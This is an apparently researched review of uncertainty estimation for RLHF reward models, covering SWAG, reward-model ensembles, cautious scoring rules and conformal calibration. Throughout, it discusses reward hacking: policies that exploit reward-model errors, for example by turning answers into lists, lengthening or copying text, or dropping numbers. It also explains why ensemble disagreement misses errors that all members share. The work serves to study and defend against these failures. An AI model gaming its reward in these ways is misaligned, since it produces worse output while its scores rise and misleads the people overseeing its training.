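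The poor result may partly reflect the settings. The largest step size for SWAG was 0.00001, and accuracy on the first two problems was still excellent at the setting with the best coverage, so larger steps might have widened the intervals with little loss of accuracy. The third problem left less room for this, because the setting that reached 75% coverage was already much less accurate than the ensemble. The fourth problem is an exception to the general pattern, but neither method came near 95% coverage on it. The networks were also tiny, with 2,651 to 20,501 parameters. Still, SWAG's intervals can be far too narrow even on familiar inputs, and checking accuracy does not reveal the problem.

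### A Gaussian around every ensemble member

An ensemble covers several distinct solutions but treats each one as a point. Adding a local spread around every member, as MultiSWAG does, ought to bring it closer to the full posterior. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, tested that idea with SWAG and two other local approximations. They trained 30 networks for each of five combinations of model and dataset, covering images, film reviews and molecules, and built ensembles of up to 20. For an image classifier on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the results were:

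| Ensemble size | ECE, plain | ECE, with SWAG | Log probability, plain | Log probability, with SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.066 | 0.020 | −1.022 | −0.960 |
| 2 | 0.019 | 0.037 | −0.885 | −0.863 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.063 | −0.799 | −0.802 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.073 | −0.770 | −0.782 |
| 20 | 0.049 | 0.079 | −0.755 | −0.772 |

The log probability is averaged over the correct labels, so values closer to zero are better. SWAG clearly helped a single network. With two networks it improved the log probability but worsened the calibration, and with five or more it worsened both. The other datasets mostly followed the same pattern, and plain ensembles did better once they were large. The main exception was the molecule data.

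Too few samples can't explain this, because the researchers used 200 and performance levelled off at about that number. They point to earlier work showing that an ensemble of well-calibrated members can be underconfident. Averaging members that disagree makes the predicted probabilities less extreme, and adding a spread around each member makes them less extreme still. Consistent with this, shrinking all the Gaussians by a common factor improved the log probability in nearly every case they tried. On CIFAR-10, some intermediate widths did better than both the full Gaussians and no Gaussians, though the benefit faded as the ensembles grew. The best width for a SWAG model therefore changes when the model is part of an ensemble.

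Large ensembles with a local spread were still very slightly better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. This has some value in reward modelling, where unfamiliar responses are the main concern, but SWAG took a lot of computation. For the smaller image networks, Jordahn and colleagues started from a network trained for 100 epochs and tried 21 learning rates for 100 epochs each, which is enough computation to train about 21 new networks.

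### SWAG on reward models

None of these SWAG experiments used preference data, and direct tests on reward models seem scarce. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), for example, trained reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B on four preference datasets. It compared its method with a standard reward model, an ensemble, a reward model with several output heads, and a method that adds constructed training pairs, but not with SWAG.

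The closest evidence comes from WARM, where Ramé and colleagues found that averaging checkpoints from a single reward-model run, as SWA does, gave worse results than averaging models from separate runs. They suggest that the early checkpoints were too inaccurate and the late ones too similar. SWAG fits its Gaussian to late checkpoints from a single run. If those hardly differ, its error bars will be narrow even when the preference data contain little information about a response. A higher learning rate would make the checkpoints differ more, but then the developer's choice of rate would determine the width of the error bars.

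There is some evidence for using MultiSWAG on adapters with a handful of separate runs, and very little for using SWAG on one run. *Uncertainty-Aware Natural Language Inference with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2023) sensibly requires SWAG to outperform SWA to justify the extra work of estimating a covariance. The standard should be higher for a reward model, because better probabilities on held-out pairs would not show that the error bars work. Someone would need to train a policy against the reward model and check whether the error bars widen on the responses the reward model overrates.

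## Disagreement between separately trained reward models

An ensemble of separately trained reward models takes more compute than methods that work within one training run. But researchers have run the most relevant test on ensembles, training policies against them and checking whether the members disagree about responses that one member overrates.

### How a policy finds a reward model's errors

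The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an error, and that both vary independently across responses with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero across all responses, but the top-scoring response out of 16 scores about 2.5 above average, and half of that is error, because selecting for high scores favours overrated responses as well as good ones. With 1,000 responses, the winner's average error grows from 1.25 to about 2.3.

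Quality still improves in this example, but only half as fast as the score. Reinforcement learning can do worse, because it changes the policy itself and can lead it to responses unlike any that the raters compared. The reward model's errors on those responses may be much larger than the differences in quality, so the score can keep rising while quality falls. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation.

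The usual defence against a policy exploiting reward model errors is to penalise it for drifting from the starting model. This limits the damage, but as Eisenstein and colleagues point out, it doesn't correct the errors, and it also holds the policy back where the reward model is right. An ensemble could be more selective, because when one member overrates a response and the others don't, the average is lower than that member's score and the spread is wide.

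### What a new seed changes

A reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a small final layer, the head, that turns the model's last features into a score. "Training it again" can mean anything from a new head to a new pretraining run. In the table, M, A and L are the numbers of parameters in the language model, a LoRA adapter and a head:

| What differs between members | Parameters for k members | What all members share |
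|---|---|---|
| Head | M + kL | All the features |
| Head and adapter | M + kL + kA | The language model under the adapters |
| Whole fine-tuned model | k(M + L) | The pretrained starting weights |
| Pretraining as well | k(M + L) | Architecture, preference data, source of pretraining text |

The last two rows need the same memory, but the last also needs k pretraining runs, which few developers can afford.

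The first three rows come from Zhang, Chen and colleagues' *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024). They built three-member ensembles from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and used GPT-4 to judge the responses. Every kind of ensemble beat a single reward model. With best-of-n sampling, ensembles of adapters did as well as ensembles of whole models. After reinforcement learning, ensembles of adapters scored 4.35 on a benchmark of two-turn conversations and ensembles of heads scored 4.20, a gap about as large as its standard error.

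Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* that three heads on one shared language model protected a policy from overoptimisation about as well as three whole models. Sharing the model saves compute, as they point out, but the result may also mean that the three whole models, all fine-tuned from the same weights, were hardly more varied than the three heads.

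### Twenty-five reward models per task

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much the pretraining run matters. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Each of the five had a different seed, which set its starting weights and its sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, producing 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news without factual errors.

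The reward models' accuracy on familiar pairs hardly varied. At the largest size, it averaged 71.4% on the Reddit task and 69.2% on the assistant task. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked the same one only 39% to 45% of the time, depending on task and size. Two models from the same pretraining run agreed 55% to 70% of the time. Random picks would agree 6% of the time.

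A fine-tuning ensemble, whose members share a pretraining run, misses some of the error in the winning responses' scores. At the largest model size on the Reddit task, picking the best of 64 summaries raised the average score from 0.67 to 2.88 under the reward model used to pick them. Other reward models from the same pretraining run gave those summaries an average score of 2.63, which removes 11% of the gain. Reward models from different pretraining runs gave them 2.35, which removes 24%. Even 24% probably underestimates the error, because all the models learned from the same preference data.

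As reinforcement learning optimized a policy against one of the reward models, the models' rankings of its summaries became less similar, especially when the drift penalty was weak. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use disagreement as a warning.

The researchers then built two kinds of five-member ensemble. Members of a fine-tuning ensemble share a pretraining run, and members of a pretraining ensemble don't. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the chosen response beat one from the starting model, using the best of 64 summaries or 32 assistant replies. The judge was a larger reward model:

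| Task and size | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | Pretraining ensemble, mean | Pretraining ensemble, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, small | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 | 72.7 |
| Reddit, medium | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 | 84.1 |
| Reddit, large | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 | 88.3 |
| Assistant, small | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 74.1 |
| Assistant, medium | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 | 77.6 |
| Assistant, large | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 | 79.2 |

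Pretraining ensembles did best throughout, and taking the lowest score instead of the average usually made results slightly worse. The judge had been trained on the same preference data as the ensembles and could make the same errors, so Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the test for the largest models with a separate language model, PaLM 2, as the judge. Single models again did significantly worse on both tasks. Pretraining ensembles still beat fine-tuning ensembles on the Reddit task, but their advantage on the assistant task was not significant.

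Reinforcement learning puts much more pressure on the reward model. These are the larger judge's average scores for assistant policies trained against the smallest reward models:

| Drift penalty | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | Pretraining ensemble, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, using an ensemble makes little difference. As the penalty weakens, the policy trained with a single reward model starts reward hacking first, followed by the one trained with the fine-tuning ensemble. The pretraining ensemble prevents reward hacking the longest, but its policy also gets worse in the last row.

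### Hacks that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues also read what the policies wrote, and identified five habits that pretraining ensembles failed to prevent:

- Assistant policies turned answers into lists. About 50% of the ensemble policy's answers were lists, compared with 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
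- They also copied passages from the original post that were twice as long.
- News summaries became much shorter.
- They also left out numbers, which removes one way to make a factual error.

The researchers also trained a policy against each member separately and concluded that all members scored these habits as improvements. The evidence is least clear for lists, because only three of the five members' policies reached about 50%. For the other habits, the members' policies moved in the same direction as the ensemble's. An error bar based on the members' disagreement would have given little warning of these habits.

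They suggest that ensembles show uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but poorly far from the training data, where every member can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. This happens in the footnote example if the score is a weighted sum of features, because every member that trains to convergence on the same pairs learns nearly the same weight on footnotes. They all give ten footnotes a bonus of about 0.4, with almost no spread, although the posterior standard deviation of that bonus is 0.41.

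### A more hopeful result

Two months before that work appeared, Coste, Anwar and colleagues reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) that ensembles could practically eliminate the problem. They used a design from Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a "gold" reward model, here with 7 billion parameters, stands in for people. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between raters, then trained five much smaller reward models on these labels, with 44 million parameters each in the main experiments. The five models shared their pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the head and the order of the data. The researchers then used the gold model to evaluate the policies.

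They compared three rules for combining the five scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance. With best-of-n sampling, all three improved the final gold score over a single model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Of the three rules, only the mean led to some overoptimisation with noisy labels at the largest n they tried, 12,500 responses.

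In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation without a drift penalty and stopped it with a small penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. When the policy trained on the mean score with noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold, as one would hope, because the policy was moving towards responses on which the members disagreed. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean score limited the increase to about 20%.

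The experiments conflict less than their conclusions do, since both found that ensembles beat single models and that reinforcement learning could still overwhelm them. Several differences in design explain the rest:

- The gold model supplied the labels and also judged the results. If it overrated lists, the members would learn to overrate them, and the test would count more lists as an improvement. Human preferences offer no such protection.
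- Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random. Each member reacts to random mistakes partly in its own way, so combining members helps. Combining them can't remove a bias that the raters share.
- Their policies trained for 3,000 steps. Eisenstein and colleagues trained theirs for 20,000, roughly to convergence at each penalty, which gave them longer to find shared errors.
- Eisenstein and colleagues looked for particular bad habits in the text, as well as for a fall in a judge's score.

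Eisenstein and colleagues' design is closer to real use on each of these points. Coste and colleagues' results show how well an ensemble can work when its members make mostly different errors.

### Ten heads on one language model

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, scored the same responses with ten reward models. The scores varied widely for one harmless answer about who created Superman. Across four benchmark datasets, the variance of the ten scores for preferred answers ranged from about 3 to 14 (a standard deviation of 1.7 to 3.7). For scale, a gap of 2.2 between two answers' scores implies a 90% preference for the higher-scoring one. The gap between the preferred and rejected answers also varied substantially across models, even though taking the gap cancels any arbitrary constant a model adds to its scores.

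The ten models were heads of 2,048 weights each on one frozen Gemma language model with 2 billion parameters, although Gopalan described them as trained completely independently in a talk also called *Towards Reliable Alignment*. The language model had already been trained on the preference data with one head attached. All ten models therefore shared every feature, and the experiment measures only the disagreement that the heads add.

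The training settings help to explain why the reward models disagreed so much even though the language model was frozen. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025), the later version of the work, lists a learning rate of 0.00001, falling over 2,060 steps. The optimiser, a form of Adam, moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so a weight could move about 0.01 in total. A common default for a layer of this size draws each starting weight at random from between −0.022 and 0.022. If the heads started that way, they could not have moved far from their random starting points, and much of the disagreement is probably left over from them. That disagreement still has some value, because random starting weights can act as a prior. But the width of the error bar then depends on the starting range, which developers rarely choose with error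 bars in mind.

Banerjee and Gopalan also used the variance to make a policy more cautious. Instead of lowering the reward, they strengthened the drift penalty on responses whose scores varied more. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to continue the openings of film reviews, and trained 40 policies with the ordinary penalty and 40 with theirs. A much larger reward model judged the results:

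| Policies (2024) | Average score | Variance between policies |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Ordinary penalty | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Variance-based penalty | 0.22 | 0.012 |

The cautious policies were more consistent, but they improved only a fifth as much on average as the ordinary ones. In the 2025 version, by contrast, the average scores were statistically indistinguishable, at 0.34 for 80 cautious policies and 0.31 for 80 ordinary ones. Only 5% of the cautious policies did worse than the starting model, compared with 29% of the ordinary ones.

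It is hard to tell how much of this came from knowing which scores were unreliable. In the 2024 experiment, the researchers adjusted the penalties so that both groups drifted equally far from GPT-2. But the 2025 objective, as written in its main algorithm, multiplies the penalty by the variance. If the variances were as large as on the benchmarks, the penalty would be several times stronger for nearly every response, and a uniformly stronger penalty might have reduced the risk too.

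### One formula behind the three rules

The mean, the minimum and the mean minus a multiple of the variance look like separate inventions. Hahami and colleagues derive all three from a single formula. They treat the reward r of a response as uncertain, with a distribution p, and imagine an adversary who may replace p with a more pessimistic distribution Q. The adversary pays for each change in proportion to the KL divergence between the two. The cautious reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

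minimum over Q of (average of r under Q) + β · KL(Q ‖ p)

The best choice for the adversary is to multiply the probability of each reward by e^(−r/β), which shifts weight towards low rewards, and then normalise. Substituting that back gives

cautious reward = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

where E is the average under p. For an ensemble, that is the average over its members. The three rules follow from it:

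- When β is very large, changes are too expensive for the adversary, Q stays equal to p, and the formula gives the mean.
- When β is close to zero, changes are almost free. The lowest score dominates the average, and the formula gives the minimum.
- When p is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², E[e^(−r/β)] equals e^(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the formula gives μ − σ²/(2β). That is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

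Hahami and colleagues suggest setting λ to the β used in the drift penalty, so that λ no longer needs tuning. They acknowledge that the two play different roles and could have different values.

Suppose eight of ten members give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the minimum is −1. The variance is 1.6, dividing by nine, as Hahami and colleagues do. (Coste and colleagues divide by the number of members, which would give 1.44.) At β = 1, the exact formula gives

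−log(0.8 × e^(−2) + 0.2 × e^(1)) = −log 0.652 = 0.43

The variance rule gives 1.4 − 1.6/2 = 0.6. It is less cautious here than the exact formula because it assumes the scores follow a bell curve, but two members score far below the rest. In the exact formula, the adversary raises the weight on those two members from 20% to 83%.

The comparison changes with β:

| β | Exact formula | Variance rule |
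|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −6.60 |

In the last row, the variance rule gives a reward far below any member's score, so no weighting of the ten members could produce it. This matters in practice because Eisenstein and colleagues used drift penalties between 0.01 and 0.5. Coste and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing λ separately. They used values such as 0.1 and 0.5, whereas β = 0.1 implies a λ of 5.

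Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of members is too few to estimate the shape of the distribution beyond its mean and variance. Even the variance estimate is imprecise. For Gaussian scores from K members, its relative standard error is √(2/(K − 1)), which is about 71% for five members and 47% for ten. Reducing it to 10% would take 201 members. With five, there is a 9% chance that the estimated variance for a given response is less than a quarter of the true value. A policy that searches through many responses will tend to find some whose variance is badly underestimated, so it can exploit errors in the variance estimate as well as errors in the score.

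The experiments don't favour one rule. Coste and colleagues got better results from the cautious rules when labels were noisy, and Ahmed and colleagues chose the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean usually performed best or close to it, and Zhang and colleagues found no real difference between the mean and a rule that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. One likely reason is that much of the benefit comes from averaging. Caution adds something only when at least one member gives the bad response a low score. If all ten members wrongly give it 2, the mean and minimum are both 2, the variance is zero, and the exact formula gives 2 at every β.

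### Shared errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no formula based only on the members' scores can detect an error they all share. Suppose ten members all give an answer formatted as a list a score of 2. The answer may deserve a 2, or it may deserve −1 and every member has overrated it by 3. The scores are identical in both cases, so nothing computed from them can distinguish the two.

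They also work out how much a shared error matters. Suppose each member's error is a shared part with variance C plus an individual part with variance U, all independent. For J members,

variance of the average score's error = C + U/J

expected disagreement = U × (J − 1)/J

C appears only in the first line and never affects the disagreement. If v is the variance in the first line and the errors have no heavy tails, best-of-n sampling overrates its chosen response by at most √(2v log n) on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. With C = 0.25, U = 1 and n = 16:

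| Members | Variance of the error, v | Limit on average overrating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.63 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 1.20 |

The first few members help a lot. After that, the shared part dominates, and adding more never brings the limit below 1.18. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the trained policy. If the members are unbiased, the policy's true reward approaches the best achievable at a rate of 1/√n for n members. If they share a bias, the policy still converges, but to the one that the biased average favours.

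Ensemble members built on one pretrained model probably share biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma, scoring every possible one-word reply to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. In one pair that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom". Across many prompts, Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement, and Gemma-based models to words about relationships. The difference was already present in the pretrained models, and it persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data. Comparing ten reward models trained from Llama with different seeds would therefore not show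 that their values depend partly on the choice of Llama.

Mixing base models takes less compute than pretraining five times, but it isn't sufficient. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems, using the plain average of judgements from four language models of different families as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. The judges were general language models answering "yes" or "no" about a solution, and one of them was the model being trained. Combining trained reward models with a more cautious rule than averaging might have delayed the fall in accuracy.

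Detecting a shared error requires outside evidence about quality, such as new human ratings or a program that checks answers. Afrin and Shihab warn that this evidence has its own noise. If a developer measures every member's error against one stronger judge, each mistake by that judge shifts all the measured errors together and looks like an error the members share. Afrin and Shihab propose using two judges and keeping only the part of the members' errors that appears when measured against both. This works if the judges' mistakes are independent, which is much more plausible for a person and an answer-checking program than for two language models trained on similar text.

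## Side-by-side tests of reward-model calibration

An ensemble can produce a better policy even if its error bars are wrong, because averaging the scores helps by itself. Researchers test the error bars directly by comparing them with the reward model's actual errors on a fixed set of responses.

### An early test on summaries

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) ran an early test of this kind. Each member of their ensemble started as a copy of the same pretrained language model with its own random final layer. They fine-tuned each whole network on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. For each member, they dropped a random half of the comparisons and counted the other half twice. The ensemble's averaged predictions were well calibrated, and calibration improved with larger models and more data.

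The spread between members was much less informative. Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full dataset and treated its predictions as the true preference probabilities. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions and compared the spread on each pair with the size of the ensemble's error. The rank correlation rose from 0.25 with 3 members to 0.36 with 42. By their calculation, the spread explained at most 13% of the variance in the error.

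This result is weaker evidence against the error bars than it seems, because even a correct error bar gives only the typical size of an error, and the error on any one pair may be much smaller. If the errors were Gaussian with exactly the stated standard deviations, and two thirds of those standard deviations lay within a factor of 1.65 of the median, the rank correlation between the standard deviations and the sizes of the errors would be only about 0.45. Gleave and Irving did not report what correlation correct error bars would have reached on their data.

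Their other experiment, whose result is harder to dismiss, used the ensemble to choose 4,096 comparisons for labelling, each time picking the most informative of 16 random candidates. Choosing the pair on which the members' predictions varied most produced no better a reward model than choosing at random, and two other selection rules also failed to beat random choice. They suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several, as Eisenstein and colleagues later did.

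Ahmed and colleagues doubt that the result extends beyond summaries, because open-ended questions might expose more disagreement. They checked only calibration, not whether the spread tracked the error.

### Four methods on the same data

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, compared four ways of putting an error bar on a reward:

- **Head ensemble:** 20 small networks that all read the features of one frozen language model.
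- **LoRA ensemble:** 8 adapters on one language model, each with its own linear head.
- **Dropout:** the method described earlier, which applies random masks to a policy trained with DPO.
- **Bayesian linear head:** a single linear layer on frozen features, with a formula for its posterior.

The ETH Zurich team trained them on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) and the Tulu 3 mixture (273,000). The team started from either general Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Qwen 3 versions that another group had already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The LoRA ensemble and dropout need more computation, so the team tried them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. The final test was RewardBench, a public benchmark of response pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning.

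The Bayesian linear head is the only one of the four that doesn't rely on random draws. If z is the list of features for a response, the score is θᵀz, and each weight in θ has a Gaussian prior with variance 1/λ. Around the best-fitting weights, the posterior is approximately Gaussian. Its inverse covariance is

H = Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the training pairs, z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the chosen and rejected responses, and w = p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the choice. The standard deviation of a score is then

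u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

This error bar, unlike dropout's, shrinks as more comparisons enlarge H, and it stays wide for a feature that rarely differs within training pairs. In the footnote example, H is about 600 in the footnote direction, so the bonus for ten footnotes has the correct standard deviation of 0.41.

*RewardUQ*, however, leaves out w, following earlier work that needed updates that took little compute. Since w is never more than 0.25, this gives the data at least four times too much weight. H becomes 2,400 and the standard deviation of the bonus falls to 0.20. The paper's intervals for this method extend only half a standard deviation each way, so the bonus is 0.4 ± 0.1. An interval of two standard deviations, using the posterior that includes w, would be 0.4 ± 0.8.

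### How the intervals are scored

*RewardUQ* gives each response's reward an interval, r ± βu, where r is the predicted reward and u is its estimated uncertainty. The factor β is 2 for the head ensemble and dropout, and 0.5 for the Bayesian head. Suppose answer A scores 1.6 ± 0.4 and answer B scores 0.4 ± 0.4. The gap between the scores is 1.2, so the probability that a rater prefers A is sigmoid(1.2) = 0.77. The upper bound on that probability uses the top of A's interval and the bottom of B's, which gives sigmoid(2.0) = 0.88, and the lower bound uses the bottom of A's and the top of B's, which gives sigmoid(0.4) = 0.60.

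The expected bound calibration error (EBCE) is the interval version of ECE. It sorts pairs into bins by their bounds and counts only violations, which are the amounts by which the observed frequency lies above the upper bound or below the lower one. Suppose raters prefer A in 55% of 1,000 pairs like this one. The ECE is 0.22, which is very poor. The lower bound is too high by 0.05, but *RewardUQ* enters each pair in both orders and the violation appears in only one, so the EBCE is just 0.024.

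Widening both intervals to ± 1.2 changes the bounds to 0.23 and 0.97 and reduces the EBCE to zero, although the reward model has learned nothing new. Bounds of 0 and 1 would give an EBCE of zero on any dataset. *RewardUQ*'s method of combining two intervals also tends to make the bounds wide. If both scores are uncertain for the same reason, such as an unfamiliar topic, that uncertainty largely cancels in the difference between them, but the bounds count it twice.

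A second set of measures penalises useless width. A judgement is confident if the two intervals don't overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and right, and the confident-false rate is the share on which it is confident and wrong. *RewardUQ* combines them into a ranking score, where a is the model's overall accuracy:

confident-true rate / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − confident-false rate / ((1 − a) + 0.2a)

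Here are four invented reward models, each right on 800 of 1,000 pairs:

| Intervals | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Accuracy when confident | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 500 | 20 | 96% | 0.54 |
| Zero width | 800 | 200 | 80% | 0.40 |
| Cautious | 300 | 10 | 97% | 0.33 |
| Extremely wide | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

The extremely wide intervals now score low, as they should. But the model with no uncertainty scores higher than the cautious one, even though the cautious model's confident judgements are right far more often. Looking at the two rates separately is better for anyone who plans to act only on confident judgements.

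### What the comparison found

The Bayesian linear head had the best ranking score in most settings, but the head ensemble beat it on UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model mattered most. The two methods that use frozen features did much better when those features came from an existing reward model. With features from a general language model, they did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which can adapt the features. However, when the starting model is an existing reward model, the error bars don't account for anything it learned wrongly from its 26 million pairs.

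Calibration looked good. For the two models that *RewardUQ* plots in detail, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, every method had an ECE below 0.1 and an EBCE below 0.01. The project's website gives upper limits of 0.10 and 0.04 for all configurations. The paper's appendix qualifies this with "typically" and reports that EBCE rises sharply for the head ensemble on the largest general model.

These figures partly reflect how the team chose the settings. For each method, they searched over learning rates, penalties and dropout rates, discarded any setting with an ECE above 0.05 or an EBCE above 0.01 on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, and kept the remaining setting with the best ranking score. This is a reasonable way to find a usable reward model, but because it rules out poorly calibrated settings, the results don't show how well calibrated a method would be with settings chosen for accuracy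 alone.

The limit on EBCE also favours wide intervals. If the roughly 1,000 held-out pairs were spread evenly over ten bins, chance alone would move the observed frequency in a typical bin by about 3 percentage points. Bounds exactly equal to the true probability would then have an EBCE of about 0.01, which is at the limit, while much wider bounds would pass easily. The ranking score counteracts this, but only among the settings that pass.

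### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction bases its intervals on observed errors instead of randomness in a network. A developer collects responses that have known ratings and were not used in training, scores them with the reward model, and sorts the errors by size. With 999 responses and a target of 90% coverage, the developer uses the 900th smallest error. If that error is 0.8, every new score gets an interval of ± 0.8. If the new responses come from the same source as the old ones, then on average at least 90% of these intervals contain the new response's rating, however poor the reward model is.

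In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) let the interval's width vary between responses. Their reward model predicts several quantiles of a response's rating, which divide the possible ratings into ranges of equal probability. Calibration then sets how many neighbouring ranges an interval must include. Where the model predicts that ratings will vary a lot, the ranges are wide and so is the interval.

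They compared this method with more than a dozen others, including MC dropout and ensembles, on three datasets where each response has a numerical rating. Each method picked the half of the test responses it was most certain about, and they measured the reward model's error on that half. The baseline used a random half. The table gives the mean squared error (MSE), with R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain, in brackets:

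| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.611 (0.357) | 1.481 (0.563) | 0.173 (0.850) |
| MC dropout | 0.437 (0.369) | 0.949 (0.607) | 0.073 (0.863) |
| Ensemble | 0.433 (0.395) | 0.473 (0.632) | 0.110 (0.881) |
| Earlier conformal method with quantiles | 0.432 (0.409) | 0.406 (0.623) | 0.147 (0.881) |
| Pan and colleagues | 0.387 (0.543) | 0.383 (0.794) | 0.013 (0.985) |

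Dropout and ensembles reduce the error by 28% to 68%, but mostly by choosing responses whose ratings are close together, which are easier for any model to predict, rather than by identifying reliable scores. R² therefore barely improves. The variance of the ratings in each chosen half equals MSE / (1 − R²). On HelpSteer, it is 0.95 for the random half and 0.69 for the half that dropout chose, a drop of 27%, almost the same as the drop in error. For the ensemble on UltraFeedback, the variance falls by 62% and the error by 68%. Pan and colleagues' own method improves both error and R².

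None of these figures is a coverage rate, so the comparison doesn't show whether any method's intervals contained the ratings as often as they should. Each method also made its own predictions, so a better score can come from better predictions as well as better error bars.

### When the conformal guarantee lapses

The coverage guarantee holds only on average over responses, which Gillis and Trappenberg list among the method's main weaknesses. For example, if intervals cover 95% of ordinary responses and 45% of unusual ones, and one response in ten is unusual, overall coverage is still 90%. Pan and colleagues prove a stronger result that holds for nearly every response, but only as the calibration set grows without limit and if the predicted quantiles converge to the true ones. A reward model that is wrong about unusual responses doesn't meet the second condition.

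The guarantee also requires ratings for calibration, but ordinary preference data contain only choices. It covers the rating a person gave, so a wide interval may reflect disagreement among raters rather than a shortage of data.

Training a policy breaks the remaining condition, that new responses come from the same source as the calibration set. In the earlier example, a score is the response's true quality plus an error, both with a standard deviation of 1. An interval of ±1.64 around the score contains the true quality for 90% of random responses. If the policy generates 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the interval contains that response's true quality about 69% of the time. With 1,000 responses, this falls to about 20%.

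*C-GRPO* (2026) gives a lower limit on coverage after such a change. Apart from a small correction for the size of the calibration set, coverage falls by no more than the total variation distance between the old and new responses. For the best of 16, that distance is 0.78, so a 90% guarantee falls to 12%. For the best of 1,000, it is 0.99, which leaves no guarantee. Actual coverage can be much higher than this limit, as in the example. *C-GRPO* also reports coverage much higher than the limit for a model calibrated on school mathematics and tested on graduate-level science questions.

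A developer could in principle restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration responses that the new policy is more likely to produce. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), practical use of this approach has been limited because the weights are hard to compute in high-dimensional problems.

Pan and colleagues report in their abstract that their method reduces reward hacking, but their experiments only test rating prediction. In their limitations section, they leave policy training largely to future work.

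### What the test labels measure

All of these tests treat the labels as correct. UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI system, so a reward model calibrated on them predicts what that system prefers. Human labels have problems too. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons between summaries, but the trained model copied the opening sentences of each article. The project's researchers blamed raters who were short of time and favoured copied text because they could quickly be sure it was accurate.

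If those raters chose a copied summary 80% of the time, a reward model that gave copies an 80% chance of winning would be perfectly calibrated. Measuring how far the model is from what the raters would endorse on reflection would require asking them again with more time, and none of these comparisons included that step.

Good calibration on a benchmark partly reflects accuracy. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, where each model picks the best of four responses. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, though the link was weaker for mathematics and precise instruction following. They leave open whether calibration makes a reward model safer to train against.

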